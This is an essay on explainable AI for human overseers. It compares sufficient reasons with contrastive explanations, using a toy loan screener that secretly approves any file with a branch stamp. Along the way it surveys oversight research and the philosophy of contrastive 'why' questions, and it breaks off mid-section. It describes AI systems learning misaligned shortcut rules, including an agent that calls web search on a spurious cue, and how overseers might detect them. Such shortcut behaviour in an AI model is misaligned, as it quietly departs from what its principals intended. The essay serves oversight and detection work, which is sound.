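# Sufficient reasons or contrastive explanations for people who oversee AI systems

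## What an overseer needs an explanation for

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that studies how to give people reasons for machine-learning systems' decisions. Two kinds of reason are common. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts about a case that guarantees the system's decision, whatever else is true of the case. A contrastive explanation is a smallest change to the case that would have altered the decision. Loan applicants, patients and engineers can all use such explanations, and so can an overseer, the person responsible for checking an AI system's decisions and for stopping or correcting the system. Unlike a loan applicant, who mostly wants to know how to get the loan, an overseer wants to know whether the system should be deciding loans this way at all.

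The European Union's AI Act requires oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, avoid relying on its output automatically, interpret that output correctly, and override or stop the system. *Article 14* mentions "interpretation tools and methods" but does not specify which to use. These duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

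### A loan screener with a bad rule

Suppose a bank has an AI system that screens loan applications. The bank wants it to approve an application if the applicant's income is adequate (A) and the repayment record is clean (B). It does, but it also approves any application with a certain branch stamp (S). In logical notation, it approves exactly when (A ∧ B) ∨ S holds, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The stamp only shows which office took in the paperwork and has no bearing on repayment.

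A feature is a property of the input that the system can use. This screener's features are A, B and S. An instance is one input, here one file, described by the values of its features. The decision rule is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the system follows, even if its designers intended a different one. Three yes-or-no features make eight possible instances, few enough to write out the bank's rule next to the system's.

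| Income adequate (A) | Record clean (B) | Branch stamp (S) | Intended rule | Actual rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | refuse | **approve** |
| yes | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | **approve** |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse | **approve** |
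| no | no | no | refuse | refuse |

The rules differ in three rows, all for stamped files that lack an adequate income, a clean record or both. A decision rule is misaligned if it differs from the intended one on at least one possible instance, even if no such instance has come up yet.

Systems pick up rules like this from their training data. Imagine that, in the years the bank's old files cover, the branch with the stamp happened to send in only customers with good incomes and clean records. In those files the stamp goes with repayment, and a rule based on it needs only one feature, while the bank's own criterion needs two. This makes the stamp a spurious feature, because it predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*,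 created a medical example by pasting a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of pre-pubescent patients, so that a model trained to estimate bone age could go by the tag. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used a training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews, keeping only those that either praised the restaurant and mentioned the ambiance or did neither. The questions "is this review favourable?" and "does it mention the ambiance?" therefore had the same answer for every review, and the model learned to go by whether the review mentioned the ambiance.

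The shortcut seems to win partly because it is simpler than the intended rule, which fits the data equally well. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small neural network whose correct answer depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is on, while a simpler, irrelevant feature correlates with that answer. During training, the irrelevant feature eventually suppresses the real signal, and it always dominates when the correlation is at its maximum. This is a theorem about a toy model, but it suggests that the screener's rule is not just an accident.

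Some definitions are narrower. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious only if it carries information about the target during training that the legitimate features lack, and carries no such information once the system is in use. The stamp would fail that test if stamped customers repaid exactly as often as other customers with good incomes and clean records, because it would then add nothing to A and B even in the old files. A system could still rely on the stamp, so the broader definition suits an overseer better. A correlation in the data also doesn't show that a system uses it. In the problem that *UNMASK* (2026) sets up, a trained model may rely on only some of the spurious patterns in its training set. An overseer who finds that the stamp correlates with repayment in the bank's old files has found a possible spurious feature, but still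 needs to find out what the screener does with it.

A forbidden feature is one that the overseer believes the decision must not depend on, whether because it is spurious or because it is legally protected. Forbidden features can predict quite well. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) concerns Earnest Operations, a company whose underwriting model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's school. The office alleged that this number made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, not that it was useless for predicting default. It also objected to a rule that automatically denied applications on the basis of immigration status. Earnest agreed to drop both. The branch stamp is an easier case, since it is spurious and nobody at the bank would defend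 it. In both cases, the judgment that the feature is forbidden comes from outside the system. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point about spurious signals, saying that someone with domain expertise has to decide that a signal is spurious.

### Right answers from a wrong rule

A misaligned rule may agree with the intended one on every case the overseer has checked. If the branch keeps sending only sound customers, the screener will approve only files that the bank would have approved. Even if bad files come in, they may be rare. Suppose one file in a thousand carries the stamp and fails the bank's criteria, and the overseer checks files at random and never misjudges one. A sample of 100 files then has about a 90% chance of containing no wrong approvals, and the overseer would have to check roughly 3,000 files for a 95% chance of finding one.

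A bad rule can go unnoticed in the same way in AI agents that choose their own tools. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), the training data paired factual questions, which typically call for a web search, with an irrelevant text cue, while mathematical questions called for running code. The agent learned to match tools to tasks, but it also learned to search when it saw the cue. This does no harm on factual questions, since searching is right anyway. The researchers found the bad rule only when they added the cue to a mathematical question and the agent searched the web. Like a stamped file with a poor income, a mathematical question with the cue is a case where the two rules give different results, and such cases may not occur in ordinary use.

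*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, yet people tend to do just that. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of domain experts 20 minutes to check an AI grader's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, which leaves under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, found this ineffective and frustrating, and asked for more insight into how the grader decides. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor sign that they have caught the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 programmers using a coding agent and found that they were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

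### Three tasks, and which of them find a bad rule

An overseer who looks at an approved file may be trying to judge whether the decision is right, judge whether the system reached it on acceptable grounds, or learn what the rule does on other files. These aims are easy to confuse, and an explanation that serves one may not help with another. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) draws part of this distinction by separating judging a system's performance from judging whether its decision logic was appropriate.

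An overseer can correctly judge one decision without detecting the bad rule behind it. For example, if the system approves a stamped file with a clean record and an inadequate income, a competent overseer sees that the approval is wrong and reverses it. But the overseer may well blame a typing error in the income field, and then the next stamped file is approved as before.

An overseer who judges the grounds for a decision learns more about the rule when those grounds are bad. One approval that rests on the stamp alone proves that the rule uses the stamp. Acceptable grounds prove much less, because the same screener, using the same rule, can also approve an unstamped file for its good income and clean record, which nobody would object to.

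Learning what the rule does on other files also helps, provided they include files the rule gets wrong. An overseer who could predict the output for all eight rows of the table would know about the three bad ones. Real systems have too many possible instances for this (30 yes-or-no features make over a billion), so the overseer learns what the rule does on only some of them. High accuracy can then mislead. If one file in a hundred is stamped and unqualified, an overseer who has never heard of the stamp and assumes the screener follows the bank's intended rule will predict 99% of its decisions correctly but miss all of its mistakes.

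*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a more formal account of what explanations can contribute. It defines a function f that gives the right answer for each input, a function g that gives the model's answer, and a function z that marks the inputs on which f and g disagree. In the 32 studies it reviews that measured people's understanding of models, every measure concerned one of these functions. The paper argues that explanation methods mostly derive their explanations from g, and that without assumptions about what a person already knows of the task, such explanations may improve the person's understanding of g but cannot improve their understanding of f or z.

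This means that even a perfect explanation of the loan screener can show the overseer only that the stamp guarantees approval. To recognize this as a defect, the overseer must already know that a branch stamp has no bearing on whether a loan will be repaid. This limitation is less of a problem for finding bad rules than for deciding individual cases. The overseer can object to the stamp knowing only that it should not matter, but needs to know a good deal about credit to tell whether a particular applicant will repay.

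### What detection demands of a person

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer the most developed recent framework for human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening where necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. In their account, error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants intervening. For that to succeed, the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly.

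The overseer can fail to catch the branch stamp at each of these points. An overseer who sees only the word "approved" on a screen learns nothing about the stamp, and an explanation is one way to supply that information (Gaube and colleagues also list logs, uncertainty estimates and alerts). If the explanation lists the stamp along with a dozen other features, the overseer may skim over it. An overseer who does notice it may take it as a sign that the branch has already vetted the customer, and so as a good reason to approve.

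Gaube and colleagues also separate real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which leads to redesigning or retraining the system. An overseer can reverse a wrong approval through real-time oversight, but removing the stamp rule takes systemic oversight and can begin only once somebody knows the rule exists.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, distinguish an overseer's sensitivity, how well the person can detect errors, from response bias, the person's tendency to report an error given the evidence. An explanation that merely makes people more suspicious will lead them to catch more bad rules but also to reject more sound ones. Counting only the bad rules caught in an experiment therefore doesn't show whether sensitivity improved. Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate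 ones, and note that detecting unfairness requires choosing a standard of fairness beforehand.

An overseer needs more than knowledge to be effective. Faas and colleagues cite an account with four requirements: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, control over one's own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. An explanation can supply only the knowledge. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues told some professionals in hiring and banking that their AI adviser took gender and nationality into account. These professionals followed its advice as readily as others followed a fair adviser's. It is hard to say how far such results apply to real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reviews the literature and finds that most work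 on oversight either uses artificial verification tasks or is largely conceptual.

### Two forms of answer

Lenders already have to decide what form an explanation should take. The Reserve Bank of India requires a lender that rejects an application to give the main reasons in writing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses what a bank should write if its credit model consists of several hundred decision trees. One of the candidates is the change that would have reversed the decision.

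Suppose a system approves a file with an adequate income, a clean record and no stamp. A sufficient reason for the approval is that the income is adequate and the record is clean, and the system approves every file that meets both conditions. A contrastive explanation is that the system would have refused the application if the record had not been clean. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes contrastive explanations as "what-if" statements that help users see which changes would achieve a desired output. That description best fits a rejected applicant, but an overseer has just as much reason to ask what would have turned an approval into a refusal as the reverse.

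Both sentences are true of the screener, and neither mentions the stamp. The sufficient reason fixes the outcome for two rows of the table, the file itself and an otherwise identical file with the stamp. The contrastive explanation compares the file with a copy that differs only in having a record that isn't clean. For other files, one or both forms of explanation may mention the stamp.

Which form better helps an overseer notice that a system decides by a spurious or misaligned rule? We can work out by logic which features each form can mention for a given file, but we need experiments to find out whether people who read the explanation notice the stamp and object to it.

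## Sufficient reasons

A screener approves a loan file that has an adequate income, a clean record and a branch stamp. An overseer who asks why could be told that the income is adequate and the record is clean, or that the file has a stamp. Both answers are true, and both are sufficient reasons for the approval, but the overseer would learn only from the second that something is wrong with the screener. Which answer the overseer gets can depend on something as trivial as the order in which a program goes through the features.

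### The definition

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, gave the definition that most later work builds on. Write f for the decision rule and x for the instance. A sufficient reason for the decision f(x) is a set z of feature values such that

- x has all the values in z,
- f(x*) = f(x) for every possible instance x* that has them too, and
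- no smaller set inside z also guarantees the decision.

For the loan file, {A, B} is a sufficient reason. The screener approves both rows of its table that have an adequate income and a clean record. Neither value is enough alone, because the screener refuses an unstamped file that has only one of them. {S} is also a sufficient reason, because the screener approves all four stamped rows. {A, S} guarantees approval too, but it fails the last condition because S guarantees approval without A.

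A sufficient reason is "smallest" only in the sense that removing any of its values would make it insufficient. {A, B} counts even though {S} has fewer values. *FAME* (2026), which presents a method for neural networks, calls any such set minimal and reserves "minimum" for the sets with the fewest features.

Logicians had this idea long before machine learning. An implicant of a formula is a combination of values that makes the formula true, and a prime implicant is one that would no longer do so if any value were removed. The screener's formula for approval, (A ∧ B) ∨ S, has two prime implicants, A ∧ B and S. A sufficient reason must also match the file being explained. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) defines it as "a prime implicant that is actually true". A stamped file with a bad record therefore has only the reason {S}, and an unstamped file with a good income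 and a clean record has only {A, B}.

Refusals also have sufficient reasons. The screener refuses a file if it has no stamp and also lacks either an adequate income or a clean record. Every sufficient reason for a refusal therefore includes the missing stamp, so an overseer who started with the refusals would notice it immediately.

The same notion has three names. Shih and colleagues called it a PI-explanation, where "PI" stands for "prime implicant". Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, called it an abductive explanation, because abduction looks for hypotheses that would entail an observation. Here the observation is the decision and the hypotheses are the instance's feature values. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, switched to "sufficient reason" to distinguish it from the necessary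 and complete reasons they also defined.

The definition applies to any system with a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, even one that calculates with probabilities. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, describes a classifier that estimates the probability of pregnancy from a blood test, a urine test and a scan, and answers yes if the probability passes a threshold. For a woman who tests positive on all three, the scan alone is a sufficient reason for the answer, and so are the blood and urine tests together, which is the same pattern as in the loan file.

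### Finding a reason by deletion

Ignatiev and colleagues find a sufficient reason by deleting an instance's values one at a time. After each deletion, a constraint solver searches for an input that has the remaining values but gets a different decision. If the solver finds one, the deleted value is restored; otherwise it stays out. After a single pass through the features, the remaining values are a sufficient reason. Two recent papers on neural networks, *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) and *Slice and Explain* (2026), still use this procedure and work on making it faster.

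Here it is on the loan file, with two different orders of deletion.

| Step | Order A, B, S | Order S, A, B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | {A, B, S} | {A, B, S} |
| 1 | {B, S} still guarantees approval, so A stays out | {A, B} still guarantees approval, so S stays out |
| 2 | {S} still guarantees approval, so B stays out | {B} does not guarantee approval, so A goes back in |
| 3 | The empty set does not guarantee approval, so S goes back in | {A} does not guarantee approval, so B goes back in |
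| Result | {S} | {A, B} |

The program can try deleting the three features in six different orders. The four orders that begin with A or B leave {S}, and the two that begin with S leave {A, B}, so the overseer sees the stamp unless the program tries deleting it first. More generally, moving a feature later in the order can cause the program to keep it but never to delete it, because fewer other values remain to guarantee the decision without it.

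The order in which features are deleted matters in larger systems too. Ignatiev and colleagues explained the decisions of a small network that distinguished handwritten ones from threes. When they deleted pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the explanation kept the bottom part of the image. They said this explanation was logically correct but might not satisfy users, because it gave no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. They suggested deleting the pixels farthest from the centre first, reasoning that the important information usually lies near the centre.

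This advice is risky for an overseer because it builds an assumption about which features should matter into the explanation of which ones do. Suppose a network relied on a tag in the corner of the image, like the hospital tag that Adebayo and colleagues pasted onto X-rays. Deleting the edges first would remove the tag from the explanation whenever the rest of the image also sufficed for the prediction. An overseer who suspects a particular feature should have the program try deleting it late.

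### Thresholds, constraints and ranges

One strange input among billions is enough to break a guarantee. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, therefore settle for a high probability. Their method generates random variations on the instance, holds the values in a candidate rule fixed, and measures how often the decision stays the same. This share is the rule's precision. A rule is an anchor if

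Pr(f(x*) = f(x) | x* satisfies the rule) ≥ τ,

where x* is a random variation and the threshold τ is 0.95 in their experiments. Since the program estimates precision from samples, it can only be confident, not certain, that a rule meets even this threshold. The method also reports coverage, the probability that the rule applies to a random variation, and among the anchors it finds it returns the one with the highest coverage. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of their own explanations, for which the probability is always 1.

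Anchors can show that a model relies on forbidden features. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model that predicted whether people released from prison would be re-arrested. One anchor for the prediction "re-arrested" was being male, black and unmarried, with one to five priors and a crime that was not against property. The researchers concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

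The preference for coverage can also hide a bad rule. Suppose 40% of the variations on the loan file have both a good income (A) and a clean record (B), 2% have a stamp (S), and neither A nor B alone reaches the precision threshold. {A, B} and {S} both have perfect precision, so the method returns {A, B} and leaves out the stamp because it is rare. However, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) point out in *A Sea of Words* that the default code for text looks for the shortest anchor, since coverage can take a lot of computation. The same policy on the loan file would return {S}. An overseer could therefore get a reassuring answer from one version of the method and an alarming answer from the other.

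Precision also depends on how the program generates its variations. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the default code for text gives each word outside the rule a one-half probability of being replaced by a placeholder for an unknown word. The result is often a meaningless sentence, and the measured precision then describes how the system behaves on text that nobody would write.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, keep the guarantee but apply it only to inputs that can occur. If doctors never prescribe two particular drugs together, the reason "this patient takes one and does not take the other" shrinks to "this patient takes one". If φ is the decision rule and κ the constraint, the new reasons for a positive decision are the ordinary sufficient reasons under the formula κ → φ, which is true for every impossible input.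 Gorji and Rubin prove that each ordinary reason contains one of the new ones, so accounting for constraints never requires a longer reason and sometimes allows a shorter one. In their example, a company's classifier shortlists a graduate who took courses in probability and artificial intelligence but not in logic. The ordinary reason includes all three facts. The new one omits probability because the school requires it for anyone who takes artificial intelligence.

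This works only if the constraint describes a real impossibility, and someone might mistake a correlation in the training data for an impossibility. Suppose the bank noticed that every stamped customer in its old files had a good income and a clean record, and treated this as a constraint. Then even a screener that followed the bank's intended rule and never used the stamp would have {S} as a sufficient reason for approving the file, because every stamped file that the constraint allows satisfies that rule. The faulty screener would have the same reasons, {S} and {A, B}. The constraint rules out the three rows on which the two screeners differ, so the explanations no longer distinguish them.

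A third modification helps with numbers and categories. An ordinary sufficient reason can mention only the instance's own values, which may be too exact to be useful when they are numbers. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes general sufficient reasons, which allow a set or range of values. In one example, a decision tree returns yes for a patient aged 42 with a body mass index of 28. The tree's cut-offs divide age and index into intervals, and the only ordinary reason is that the patient is at least 40 and has an index from 27 up to 30. One general reason is that the patient is at least 18 with an index of at least 27, and the other is that the patient is at least 40 with an index of at least 25.

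Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, get a similar result by computing an ordinary reason and then widening each value into as large a range as the decision allows. In their example of a grading system, a quiz mark of 5 and a project mark of 8 guarantee a B, whatever the exam and homework marks. After widening, any quiz mark up to 6.6 combined with any project mark from 7 to 8.8 guarantees a B. As with deletion, the result can depend on the order in which the program handles the features.

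Allowing ranges of values makes no difference for yes-or-no features. But if the loan files recorded the branch as a code number, an ordinary reason could include only the code on this file. A general reason could include every code that guarantees approval, so the overseer could see how far the problem extends.

### From one case to others

An explanation of a single decision helps an overseer more if it also applies to later decisions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, a forerunner of the anchors paper, treated the ability to predict a model's behaviour as central to interpretable machine learning. Sufficient reasons have an advantage here because, as Darwiche and Hirth prove, instances that share a sufficient reason get the same decision. An overseer who learns from one approved file that {S} is a sufficient reason can therefore predict the decision in four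 of the table's eight rows, including all three that the screener gets wrong.

Many other methods give each feature a weight, but a reader can't tell which other inputs the weight applies to. The anchors paper by Ribeiro and colleagues gives the example of a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The word "not" has a positive influence in a sentence with "not bad", so a reader might expect the same in a sentence with "not good". The anchor {not, bad} avoids this mistake because it applies only to sentences that contain both words. Anchors also did better in the paper's tests with people.

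The usefulness of a prediction from a sufficient reason depends on which cases it covers, and many of those cases may never occur. Darwiche describes a neural network that tells zeros from ones in 16-by-16-pixel images with 98.74% accuracy. For one image of a zero, three white pixels out of 256 are a sufficient reason, so the network will call any image with those three white pixels a zero, even if it looks nothing like a digit. One could object that such images are an unfair test of a network built to sort digits. Guarding against impossible exceptions can also make a reason longer than it needs to be, as in Gorji and Rubin's examples.

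Constraints and anchors both respond to this objection. *FAME* responds by guaranteeing the decision only for inputs within a small distance of the instance. But all three approaches narrow the guarantee, and they may exclude the inputs that matter most to the overseer. Suppose the guarantee for the loan file covered only files that differ from it in at most one feature. The screener approves all of those, since a file without the stamp still has A and B, and a file that lacks A or B still has the stamp. The sufficient reason would then be the empty set, and the overseer would learn nothing about the stamp. The bank's old files also made a stamped applicant with a bad record look unrealistic, but an overseer looking for a bad rule should want the guarantee to cover strange inputs, as long as they are possible.

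A more practical problem is that sufficient reasons can be long. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small neural networks on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features each. Sufficient reasons contained 60.5% of the features on average, and all of them for some instances. For handwritten digits, the average was about 64% of the pixels, or about 500 of 784, which is too many conditions for a person to check. Searching for the shortest reason takes much more computing and helps only a little. On the nine datasets where they managed to find the shortest reasons, the average fell from about 58% of the features to 53%.

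The length of a sufficient reason depends on the system. Shih and colleagues studied a classifier that guesses the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican, the shortest sufficient reasons contained nine votes. When Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same task, they found reasons of only three to five votes for that member. A long reason may also be informative, since it can mean that the decision was close. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues show an anchor with nine conditions for a man whom a model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000.

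More importantly for an overseer, decisions based on shortcuts tend to have short reasons. The stamp is a shorter reason than income and record together, and three pixels are suspicious because they are so few. The objection about length is therefore weakest when a bad rule settles a decision by itself. It is much stronger when the spurious feature affects the outcome only in combination with many others, because the overseer may then have to spot it among hundreds of features.

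Even when sufficient reasons are short, there can be too many of them. The decision about the Republican member had 30, and the number can grow exponentially with the number of features. An overseer who sees only one of 30 may miss the one that matters. A program can list several. For some simple classifiers, *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives a fast way to find a shortest reason and then list the others one by one without long waits. Ribeiro and colleagues instead choose a small set of anchors that together cover as many cases as possible. This gives a good overview, but a rule that affects 2% of files would probably be chosen late, if at all.

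Darwiche and Hirth's answer is the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or". For the loan file it is (A ∧ B) ∨ S, which includes the stamp whatever the order of deletion. It can also be much more compact than a list. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, note that even if a decision has exponentially many sufficient reasons, a program can compute the complete reason in linear time, provided the classifier is in a suitable logical form. This condition is hard to meet for a large neural network. Even a compact formula may be too hard for a person to understand, as Darwiche acknowledges in the 2023 tutorial. A program could search the formula for the stamp, but only if the overseer already suspected that the stamp might be a problem.

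### Covering laws and INUS conditions

In "Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from particular facts and at least one general law. A sufficient reason fits this covering-law model well because the decision rule serves as the law and the feature values as the facts.

Critics of the model noticed that a valid deduction can include irrelevant facts. In Henry Kyburg's example, someone casts a spell on some salt and puts it in water, where it dissolves. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, so the deduction is valid, but the spell is irrelevant. The definition of a sufficient reason excludes the spell, because salt dissolves in water without one. It doesn't exclude the branch stamp, because the stamp does guarantee approval. The "law" here is only what the screener learned to do, so deducing an approval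 from it explains the approval without justifying it.

J. L. Mackie, in "Causes and Conditions" (1965), applied a similar idea to causes. A short circuit can cause a house fire even though it isn't enough by itself (something flammable must also be nearby) and other things could have started a fire. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In an unstamped file that the screener approves, the adequate income is an INUS condition of the approval. It is not enough alone, but {A, B} would not be sufficient without it, and a stamp would have been enough for approval instead.

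Mackie added the requirement that a condition is the cause on a particular occasion only if every sufficient set that does not include it is absent. In the file with all three features, the income is not the cause of the approval because the stamp is present, and the stamp is not the cause because A and B are present. The approval is overdetermined, meaning that two or more separate sets of facts would each have produced it. Darwiche and Hirth similarly reserve the word "because" for decisions with only one sufficient reason. But {S} is still on the list of sufficient reasons for this file, so an overseer who reads the whole list will find the stamp even though removing it from the file would not change the decision.

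## Contrastive "why" questions in philosophy

An overseer who asks why the screener approved a file usually has an alternative in mind. The obvious alternative is refusal, but the overseer may also want to know why this file got through when a similar one did not. Since the 1970s, several philosophers have argued that all "why" questions work like this, so that "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than Q?" Here P is the fact to be explained and Q is the foil, an alternative that did not happen. On this view, we need to know the foil to know what would count as a good answer.

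Miller (2018) brings this work to explainable AI, and it supports a popular argument that explanations of AI decisions should be contrastive. The argument is convincing for a rejected loan applicant, who knows which foil matters, but less so for an overseer, who may be reviewing a decision that seems fine.

### How the foil changes the answer

In "Contrastive Statements" (1972), Fred Dretske noticed that stressing a different word can change what needs explaining. In one of his examples, Clyde has to marry to qualify for an inheritance, and he picks Bertha because her work keeps her away for most of the year. The answer to "Why did Clyde *marry* Bertha?" is that he wanted the inheritance. The answer to "Why did Clyde marry *Bertha*?" is that she would hardly ever be there. Neither answer fits the other question, even though both questions use the same words and are about the same wedding.

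Alan Garfinkel's example in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) is the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that banks were where the money was. Gijsbers's *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (2018) retells the exchange, saying that Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, while the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading a good life. Sober's *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* suggests that Sutton may have robbed the bank rather than the candy store because the bank had more money, but may have chosen it over the bar because bar owners keep weapons and are willing to use them.

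Bas van Fraassen gave the idea a formal structure in *The Scientific Image* (1980). In his account, a "why" question consists of

- a topic P, which is the fact in question,
- a contrast class X, which is a set containing P and its alternatives, and
- a relevance relation R, which determines what sort of thing counts as an answer.

An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It requires that P and A are true, that the other members of X are false, and that A has the relation R to P and X. Hunger is a good answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" if the alternative was throwing the apple away, but not if it was eating a different fruit.

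The relevance relation matters even when the topic and the foil stay the same. Someone who asks why blood circulates could be told that the heart pumps it or that the body's tissues need oxygen. An overseer who asks why the screener approved a file rather than refusing it could want to know which features of the file led to the approval, which training data taught the screener to use those features, or which regulation permits such loans. Sufficient reasons answer only the question about features. Van Fraassen concludes in the chapter *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* that the word "explains" depends radically on context.

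Some critics think that van Fraassen left too much to context. Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, describes Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon's objection that if R can be any relation, anything can explain anything. Anyone who uses van Fraassen's structure to judge explanations therefore still has to say what makes A relevant. There are several competing proposals for cases where A is meant to be a cause.

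### What "rather than" adds

In "The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions" (1988), Dennis Temple makes the simplest proposal, which is that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining why "P and not Q" is true. On this view, contrastive questions need no special theory.

In "Causal Explanation" (1986), David Lewis says that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must give a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. His example is why he visited Monash University in Australia rather than Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains this, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford. His wish to be among friends does not explain it, because he had friends in both places.

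Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts from John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Mill proposed finding the cause of an effect by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and looking for what differs. Lipton turns this into a requirement on explanations, which he elsewhere calls the Difference Condition. An explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q.

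The standard test case is paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis get it, and most of them don't. Suppose Smith got paresis and Jones did not. Smith's untreated syphilis is a good explanation of why he rather than Jones got paresis if Jones never had syphilis, but a bad one if Jones did. The fact and the foil are compatible here, since both men could have gotten paresis.

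| Account | Only Smith had syphilis: does it explain the contrast? | Both had syphilis: does Smith's explain the contrast? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temple's conjunction | Only if syphilis explains Smith's paresis by itself | No |
| Lewis's account | Yes | Yes, which is wrong |
| Difference Condition | Yes | No |

Lewis's account fails because it is too easy to satisfy. Smith's syphilis caused his own paresis and would not have caused Jones's, so it meets Lewis's requirement even if Jones had syphilis too. But in that case it would not explain why Smith rather than Jones had paresis. Lipton finds the same flaw in the university example. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the invitation from Monash would still meet the requirement, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

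Temple's proposal does better on this test than its critics sometimes suggest. Temple can ask for two explanations, one of Smith's illness and one of Jones's good health. Lipton attacks a different version, in which we explain P and then observe that P ruled out Q. That version fails because Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. The remaining difficulty is whether syphilis explains Smith's paresis when most people with syphilis never get paresis. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, thinks that it does. If so, Temple's proposal gives the right result.

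Temple's view is harder to defend when the fact excludes the foil. "The screener approved the file and did not refuse it" means no more than "the screener approved the file", so on Temple's view the foil would add nothing to the question. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* gives the example of the 2016 US election. Donald Trump's majority of the electoral votes explains why he became president. But someone who asks why Trump rather than Hillary Clinton became president will not be satisfied with that explanation, because they want to know why the votes went to him and not to her.

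The Difference Condition needs repairs too. Taken literally, it only lets us cite something present in the history of P. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012) point out in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* that we often cite something missing, as when we say a plant died because Daisy didn't water it. They therefore also let us cite an absence from the history of P if the corresponding event is present in the history of the foil. An overseer needs this amendment because the screener refuses some files that lack a stamp for that reason.

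Lipton also admits that he has no general account of which events "correspond". The fact that Cambridge did not invite Lewis doesn't help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, but it is hard to give a rule that excludes it. Sober argues that the two histories need not be separate. If a coin is heavily biased towards heads, the bias explains both why it landed heads and why it did not land tails.

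Eric Barnes argues in "Why P rather than Q?" (1994) that a contrast between P and Q makes sense only if both are possible outcomes of a single type of causal process. Approving and refusing a file clearly meet this condition. An overseer's question about why the screener approved a file that a loan officer refused may not meet it, if the two reach their decisions in very different ways. There may then be no single difference to find, only a separate, unrelated explanation for each decision.

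### Contrasts when chance is involved

Paresis is partly a matter of luck, which raises the further problem of whether anything can explain why an outcome went one way rather than the other when it could easily have gone differently. In *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, Hitchcock (1999) argues that if we can explain chance outcomes at all, we can also explain contrasts between them.

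His test asks whether the proposed explanation X changes the probability of P, once we take for granted that exactly one of P and Q is true. With B for the background assumptions, X is relevant when

Pr(P | X, B, exactly one of P and Q) ≠ Pr(P | B, exactly one of P and Q).

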